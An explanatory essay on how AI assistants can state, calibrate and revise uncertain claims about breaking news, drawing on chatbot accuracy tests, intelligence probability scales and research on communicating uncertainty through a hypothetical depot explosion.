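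The products change quickly, and so does their ranking. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and that 90% failed when bias and poor sources were also counted. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports accuracy scores from the same study of 91% for ChatGPT, 75% for Gemini, 59% for Claude and 57% for Grok. Only months earlier, Grok had been among the best in the BBC-based test and GPT-5 the weakest of the newer models. The versions, questions and scoring rules all differed, so we can't tell which caused the reversal. It would be unwise to choose an assistant for a crisis based on one ranking.

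### How the tests treat an unconfirmed claim

Suppose an assistant answers the question about the depot by saying that three news sites report a missile, that the ministry denies it and that the cause is unconfirmed. At four in the morning this is a good answer, but the tests would treat it very differently:

| Test | Would the answer get credit? |
|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Yes, because its guidance asks for the level of certainty that the evidence warrants and lists an overconfident tone as a fault |
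| Suzgun and colleagues, ordinary questions | No, because the chatbot must choose one of five definite answers |
| Suzgun and colleagues, false details | Possibly, because "Insufficient information to answer" is an option |
| LiveNewsBench | The question would not appear, because its answer could change |
| NPR and NewsGuard | Not full credit, because an answer to a neutral question must open with an accurate yes or no |
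| Full Fact, false claims and images | Probably, because it recorded false statements |
| Full Fact, daily questions | Yes, because communicating uncertainty is one of the things it rates |

NPR's rule is sensible for stories that fact-checkers have already disproved, because "unconfirmed" is too weak a description of them. If the rule were applied to a live rumour, a lucky guess would score higher than an accurate account of the evidence. In the tests that do reward caution, journalists can judge whether an answer sounds too sure, but they don't compare stated probabilities with outcomes, so their ratings can't show whether an assistant is well calibrated.

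Overconfidence was very common in an earlier test that did record it. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* describes how, in early 2025, the Tow Center asked eight search tools to identify the source of extracts from news articles. ChatGPT got 134 of 200 wrong, signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer, according to the German broadcaster DW. Identifying an extract is a narrow task and the products have changed since, but it would be just as useful to count how often a tool signals doubt when it is wrong about a live crisis.

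A version of LiveNewsBench with questions whose answers change as events unfold is in development. To be useful for a crisis, it would have to score each answer against what was known at the time. An assistant that gave the latest confirmed death toll at noon would then be marked right even if the toll had doubled by evening, and one that guessed the final figure without evidence would be marked wrong.

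## How to state an assessment and revise it

An answer about the depot can be right at 4 a.m. and out of date a few hours later, so the user needs to know from it how likely each claim is, why, and what could change. Intelligence services have fixed rules for expressing likelihood, and researchers have tested how well readers understand the resulting statements.

### Words, numbers and ranges

American analysts who express likelihood in words must take them from a list in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive better known as ICD 203. British analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

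| United States (ICD 203) | Range | United Kingdom (Probability Yardstick) | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
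| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

NATO's 2016 standard has only five terms, and "likely" covers 60% to 90%. The same probability can therefore have a different term on each scale. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one and an "even chance" on NATO's. The British scale has no term for exactly 50%, which was the central estimate for the depot missile after one report.

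The British guidance recommends words over numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure like 55% would look too precise. It is also meant to stop analysts from writing that something "might" happen, which implies a judgement without making one. The worry about precision is reasonable, but analysts could also address it by writing "about 55%" or "between 40% and 70%". In the Good Judgment Project, rounding forecasts to two or three categories made them much less accurate, which shows that the numbers carried information.

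Jeremy Levin makes a stronger objection in the *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025). Suppose a man has gone to four of the 17 parties he was invited to, which suggests a 24% chance that he will go to the next one. But he went to three of the five given by his wife's friends, one of the five given by his own friends and none of the seven given by his colleagues, so the figure could also be 60%, 20% or zero. Levin concludes that analysts with few past cases should estimate their certainty by mapping out the arguments rather than calculating a probability.

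The example shows that a base rate depends on the choice of comparison group, as it did for the depot. But an analyst who has mapped the arguments and thinks the man will probably go can still state the final judgement as a number, such as 70%, and someone can later check how often such judgements were right.

People also use vague words to persuade. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, ran experiments in which people could pass on an estimate as a number or in words. In one, academics described effect sizes from economics papers to government policymakers. People took advantage of the vagueness of words when they wanted to push the reader in one direction. An assistant has no obvious reason to do this, but the officials and commentators it quotes often have one. If a ministry says that an enemy strike is "highly probable", the assistant should quote the phrase rather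 than turn it into a percentage.

### What readers understand

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. They asked for the lowest and highest probabilities the writers could have meant, along with a best guess, then compared each person's range with the official one. If the official range is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

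Readers who saw only the words had an average overlap of 32%. When the official range followed in brackets, the overlap rose to 66%. Neither a link to the full table nor a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase helped much. In a pilot, only four of 12 people noticed the box. So an assistant shouldn't rely on a glossary that users have to open.

The overlap measure penalises readers who interpret a term narrowly. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 10–15% is within the official range but scores only 33%. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* re-analysed the answers without this penalty. Agreement rose in every format but was still higher with the brackets.

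That leaves open whether the words add anything once the numbers are there. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared the formats using NATO's scale and 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Each participant read a fictional forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. It gave the likelihood in words, as a range, or as both, and the participant estimated the probability that the analyst had in mind. The table covers the participants who had been able to see NATO's full scale beforehand:

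| Format | Best estimate within NATO's range | Best estimate of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Words only ("likely") | 40% | 37% |
| Words and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only ("60–90%") | 69% | 6% |

When the forecast used only words, the typical reader gave nearly the same number for "likely" as for "unlikely", close to 50%. This may be partly because the forecast was about whether half of the civilians would survive or die, and a hurried reader could easily have repeated that figure. But when Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who answered about 50%, the formats with numbers still did better.

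Numbers didn't completely solve the problem. Nearly a third of the people who saw "60–90%" or "10–40%" gave a best estimate outside the range they were shown. The experiment also didn't test single figures such as "about 75%", which an assistant would most naturally use.

A range can mean two things. In "likely (55–80%)", the figures define the word "likely", and the analyst may think the probability is exactly 60%. In "between 20% and 90%, depending on how often the site reports missiles wrongly", the range shows how unsure the analyst is. *On measuring agreement* suggests dropping words like "likely" so that a range can always have the second meaning. An assistant could get the same benefit by briefly saying what the range means.

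### Analytic confidence

Many services add a separate label, *analytic confidence*, for how well founded a probability is. British analysts rate it as low, moderate or high after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the situation is. They also state briefly what limits their confidence and, where appropriate, how they could increase it.

ICD 203 forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This seems wise, because few readers could work out the chance of an attack from "high confidence that an attack is unlikely." For the depot at four in the morning, an analyst might write, "There is a roughly even chance of a missile. Confidence is low because the reports may share one origin."

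Irwin and Mandel object in a NATO research report that confidence is not independent of probability. An analyst with little evidence should stay near the base rate, so a probability far from it already implies strong evidence. "Almost certain, with low confidence" is close to a contradiction unless the base rate was very high. A confidence label can also make readers count a weakness twice. If the analyst has already lowered the missile's probability from 94% to 57% because two reports may be copies, a reader who sees "low confidence" may lower it again.

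The objection is much weaker near the middle of the scale, where the probability doesn't indicate how much evidence is behind it. But the user needs to know which of several things "low confidence" refers to. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the responsiveness of the judgement to new information. In one experiment, these three had different effects on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In another, inexperienced forecasters could consistently tell them apart.

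At four in the morning, the evidence about the depot is poor, and defensible assumptions gave probabilities from 18% to 89%. Responsiveness is high because someone may trace the original report or photograph the debris within hours, so the user has good reason to put off any decision that can wait. If the army had sealed the site and no inquiry was planned, the evidence would be just as poor and opinions just as far apart, but the user would gain nothing by waiting. "Low confidence" describes both situations, so an assistant should replace the label with a sentence about the evidence and when more is likely to arrive.

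### Whether stated uncertainty lowers trust

Companies might worry that users will stop trusting an assistant that admits doubt. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested a similar concern with 10,519 people who read statistics about COVID-19. When the text gave a numerical range, people's trust in the number fell slightly or not at all, and their trust in its source did not change. This is close to ideal, since people should trust an uncertain number a little less.

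The effect doesn't seem to depend much on the reader's opinions. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, used texts about contested subjects such as immigration, including in a trial on the BBC News website. Readers' existing beliefs influenced whether they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the stated uncertainty.

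Some people react badly to stated uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies in which officials gave a range for a health risk. Between 25% and 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. None of these studies tested an assistant in an emergency, when people may want a definite answer more.

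*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments comparing forecasters who used words with forecasters who used numbers. When a low-probability forecast turned out wrong, forecasters who had used numbers lost less credibility, and when it turned out right, those who had used words gained more. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts. People also took a clearer recommendation from words, and a clearer idea of the probability from numbers. The recommendation people take from words could be dangerous in a crisis, because "the fire is unlikely to spread" sounds like advice to stay, while "there is a 20% chance that the fire will spread" may lead people to leave the building.

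Too much trust is probably the bigger problem for chatbots. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People found it more credible when its style was more conversational.

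The researchers, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, also tested ways to make users more careful. Some users saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could press a button to check it, some had to press the button before going on, and the rest got nothing. The icon alone didn't help. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half of those who could choose whether to press it did. People who chose to check may have been more sceptical from the start, so the optional button may have reduced trust less than the result suggests.

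A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" probably does little, because it is much like the icon. An assistant would do better to link a doubtful claim to the one page that could settle it, such as the port authority's latest bulletin, and to answer questions about an emergency in a plain style.

### When to assert, attribute or abstain

An assistant can *assert* a claim as fact, *attribute* it to whoever made it, or *abstain*, asserting neither the claim nor its negation. The choice depends on how probable the claim is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

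Let p be the probability that the claim is true, F the cost of asserting it if it is false, and W the cost of withholding it if it is true. Suppose that the other two outcomes cost nothing. The expected cost of asserting is then (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of withholding is pW. Asserting is better when (1 − p)F is less than pW, which is the same as

p > F/(F + W)

If making a false statement is nine times as bad as omitting a true one, the threshold for making a statement is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. The same rule applies to the negation, "it was not a missile", whose probability is 1 − p. If the same ratio holds for both statements, the assistant would say it was a missile when p is above 0.9, say it was not when p is below 0.1, and abstain in between.

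At four in the morning, the probability of the depot's missile claim is well inside that interval. Even the most favourable assumptions about a single report gave only 89%, so the assistant can decide without knowing the exact probability. If the range of estimates crossed the threshold, the assistant would be safer abstaining and explaining which assumption matters.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, and it varies enormously between statements about the same event:

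| Statement | Cost if false | Cost of withholding it if true | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A missile caused the explosion" | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| "Leave the area around the harbour now" | 1 | 19 | 0.05 |
| "The neighbouring country fired the missile" | 49 | 1 | 0.98 |

Someone who evacuates unnecessarily loses a night's sleep, but someone who stays beside a tank that explodes may die. A false accusation can help justify retaliation against innocent people, while delaying a true one by a day usually does little harm. An assistant that required 90% confidence for every statement would fail to warn people of a 30% risk to life, and would accuse a country despite a 9% chance of being wrong.

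A low threshold for advising people to leave doesn't justify claiming that the danger is certain. If there is a 10% chance that a second tank will explode, the assistant should tell people to go and give the risk as about one in ten, not write that the tank is about to explode. People who discover that a warning was exaggerated may ignore the next one, so the harm from frequent false alarms goes beyond lost sleep.

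If a claim falls below the threshold but the user needs to know that someone has made it, as with the ministry's denial, the assistant should usually attribute it. But an attributed accusation can do almost as much harm as a direct one. If an anonymous post names a dock worker as a saboteur, the assistant should leave out the name, because "according to a post" would not protect the worker.

How much harm a wrong answer would do is a matter of judgement, and an assistant rarely knows who is asking. The same answer might go to a resident deciding whether to leave and a journalist about to publish. A company could set default estimates of harm for each type of claim and let the assistant adjust them when a user explains why they are asking. People could still argue about the numbers, but a company that uses one threshold for everything has also made a judgement about harm, without noticing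 it.

### Too much hedging

Constant hedging can make an answer useless. If every sentence contains "reportedly" or "it appears", the user can't tell that the explosion is certain and the missile is not. An assistant can also hedge to avoid blame, as officers may have done when they graded so many reports B2. ICD 203 tells analysts not to reduce their risk of being wrong by avoiding difficult judgements.

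In the same issue of the *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* as Levin's article, Gideon Manger and Sanne van der Weide examine assessments that analysts in the Dutch armed forces wrote during training. According to the editor's summary, the "50–50" assessments were less rigorous and less useful to readers. But the analysts may have chosen 50–50 most often for the hardest questions, so the study doesn't show that bolder numbers would have been better.

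The objection applies to vague hedges but not to informative ones. "The cause is unclear" would fit almost any explosion. "About 50%, because the three news reports may come from one post" gives the user a judgement and a reason, and the estimate would change if the reports turned out to be independent. The threshold rule also limits hedging. Anything above the threshold needs no qualifier, so the assistant can write that the depot exploded shortly after two.

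It also helps to state doubt early, next to the claim it applies to. A hedge in the sixth paragraph, like Meta AI's in the NPR test, is nearly useless. ICD 203 calls for the main judgement at the start.

### How to revise an assessment

Every answer about a live event should include a time. It often needs both the time of the search and the time of the source, because an assistant may search at 4:00 and find a bulletin from 2:50. The assistant should then write "the evacuation order was in force at 2:50", because "the evacuation order is in force" may already be false.

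ICD 203 also asks analysts to identify *indicators*, developments that would change a judgement. For the depot, photographs of missile parts would raise the probability of a missile, and a maintenance record showing a leaking valve would lower it. If an assistant names these in advance, users can notice when its answer is out of date, and the assistant will find it harder to explain away the evidence when it arrives.

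When a judgement changes, the directive requires analysts to say so and explain what new information or different reasoning led to the change. Daily crisis reports must note changes but needn't repeat that the rest is unchanged. An assistant could adopt this rule almost as it stands. If a user who asked at four returns at eight, the answer should begin with what has changed since four.

An assistant should also explain why its answer changed. If the death toll rises from 11 to 13 because two people have died in hospital, the earlier figure was right when the assistant gave it, and an update is enough. If new footage raises the probability of the missile claim from 50% to 75%, the earlier estimate wasn't necessarily a mistake either. But if the assistant counted three copies of one report as three witnesses, it misread the evidence and owes the user a correction. Calling that change an "update"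 would hide the error, but the assistant shouldn't apologise for every change, because users would then think that good estimates had been bad ones.

A correction should repeat the false claim clearly enough for people who believed it to recognise it. When the Associated Press corrected its error about the missile in Poland, it stated what it had wrongly reported, said the information had come from an anonymous US intelligence official, and explained what later reporting had shown. Unlike a newspaper's error, an assistant's is spread across thousands of private conversations, and most of those users won't ask again. A company could notify everyone who received a dangerous error, such as a false all-clear, but it would have to keep a record of who was told what.

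How soon a claim needs rechecking depends on how fast it can change and how much harm an old answer could do. The model should search again every time the user asks about an evacuation order, or about a death toll in the first few days. The time of an explosion hardly needs rechecking once seismic stations have recorded it. In a long conversation, the model may repeat an outdated answer from its own earlier text instead of searching again.

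In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media by Looking at Conversational Threads* (2016), Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues had journalists follow 330 Twitter rumours about nine news events. True rumours took a median of about two hours to confirm, and false ones more than 14 hours to debunk. Before a rumour was resolved, people who replied tended to support it whether or not it was true, so early support was a poor guide to its accuracy.

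A claim still unconfirmed after six hours may seem likely to be false. If true and false rumours each had a constant hourly chance of being settled, about 13% of the true ones and 74% of the false ones would still be open by then. That likelihood ratio of about 0.17 would lower a probability of 50% to 14%.

This would be far too large a change for the depot. The medians describe only resolved rumours, and nearly a third of the 330 stayed unverified. Many of the true ones probably concerned things that police or a company could quickly confirm, whereas the body best placed to confirm a missile strike may prefer to deny it. Months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon still hadn't acknowledged responsibility. The study is more useful for deciding when to check again. An assistant that checks after two hours will catch many confirmations, but it may have to keep checking into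 the next day to catch corrections.

### The depot at one, six and 48 hours

At three in the morning, the assistant has three similar news reports, a denial and conflicting casualty figures. The central estimate for a missile is 50%. A good answer might be:

> *As of 3:05 a.m.*, a fuel depot in the harbour that exploded shortly after two is still burning. Nobody has established the cause. There is about a 50% chance that it was a missile, and that estimate could change within hours. Three news sites report a missile, but their wording is similar and none names a witness. The defence ministry, which runs the air defences, calls it an accident and has given no evidence. A hospital employee says four people have died, and the port authority says eleven. It is unclear whether the news reports have separate sources, or whether the two death tolls cover the same people. Photographs of missile debris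 would make a strike much more likely. If you are near the harbour, I suggest following the port authority's latest instructions.

Suppose that by eight the assistant has traced all three reports to the anonymous video. The reports and the video therefore count as one piece of evidence, and the probability stays at 50%. A second person has published a recording from across the harbour, in which the same streak of light ends at the tanks. If such a recording is four times as likely to exist if a missile caused the explosion than if something else did, the probability rises to 80%. Nobody has yet published photographs of debris. If the assistant would have had a 15% chance of finding some by now after a real strike, their absence lowers the probability to about 77%.

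> As of 8:10 a.m., a missile looks likely, at roughly 75%, up from 50% at 3:05. Two people filmed the same streak of light from different sides of the harbour, and in both videos it ends where the fireball begins. The three news reports all came from one of those videos, so they are not separate confirmation. The defence ministry still calls the explosion an accident. The port authority now says 13 people have died and five are missing. Nobody has published pictures of debris, and there is no good evidence about who fired a missile, if there was one.

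The second answer gives the new probability first, then the reason. It also corrects an impression users may have gotten from the news sites, although the first answer already included a warning about it.

Two days after the explosion, reporters from two agencies have visited the site separately and photographed parts of a missile in the wreckage. If this evidence is 20 times as likely when a missile caused the explosion as when something else did, the probability of a missile is about 99%, well above the threshold of 90%. Both armies use this type of missile, however, so it could have been an interceptor that the country's own air defences fired. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the neighbouring country fired the missile at 80%, which is far below the threshold for an accusation.

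> This assessment is as of 2:20 a.m., 48 hours after the explosion. A missile caused the explosion. Reporters from two news agencies separately photographed parts of it at the depot. The port authority has published the names of 19 people who died, and two are still missing. The defence ministry has dropped its claim of an accident and blames the neighbouring country, whose army denies it. Both have a stake in the answer. It is not yet known who fired the missile. The neighbouring country probably did, but both armies use this type, and it may have been an air-defence missile that went astray. A serial number on the parts could settle this.

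The assistant no longer hedges about the missile, because another "reportedly" would make a well-supported fact sound doubtful. It says "probably" about who fired it, which is weaker than an assertion but still repeats an accusation. A more cautious company might leave that sentence out and give only the two governments' positions. This seems a close call, since the user would then not get the assistant's best estimate on the most important question.

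### What AI developers ask for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how the company's models should behave, says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and should generally avoid being deliberately vague. The depot answers meet both standards. But the constitution relies mostly on the model's judgement and sets no probability above which Claude may state something as fact.

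Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranked the possible outcomes. A confident right answer was best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is sensible for a quiz question, but it can't set a threshold for how confident an assistant should be before making a claim. It doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one before, and those gaps are different for an evacuation warning than for an accusation.

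The ranking also has no obvious place for the answer at 3:05. "About 50%, and here is who says what" is neither right nor wrong about the missile, but it is much more useful than no answer. Under a rule for breaking news, such an answer would be judged by the evidence available at the time and by whether the assistant changed it when better evidence appeared.
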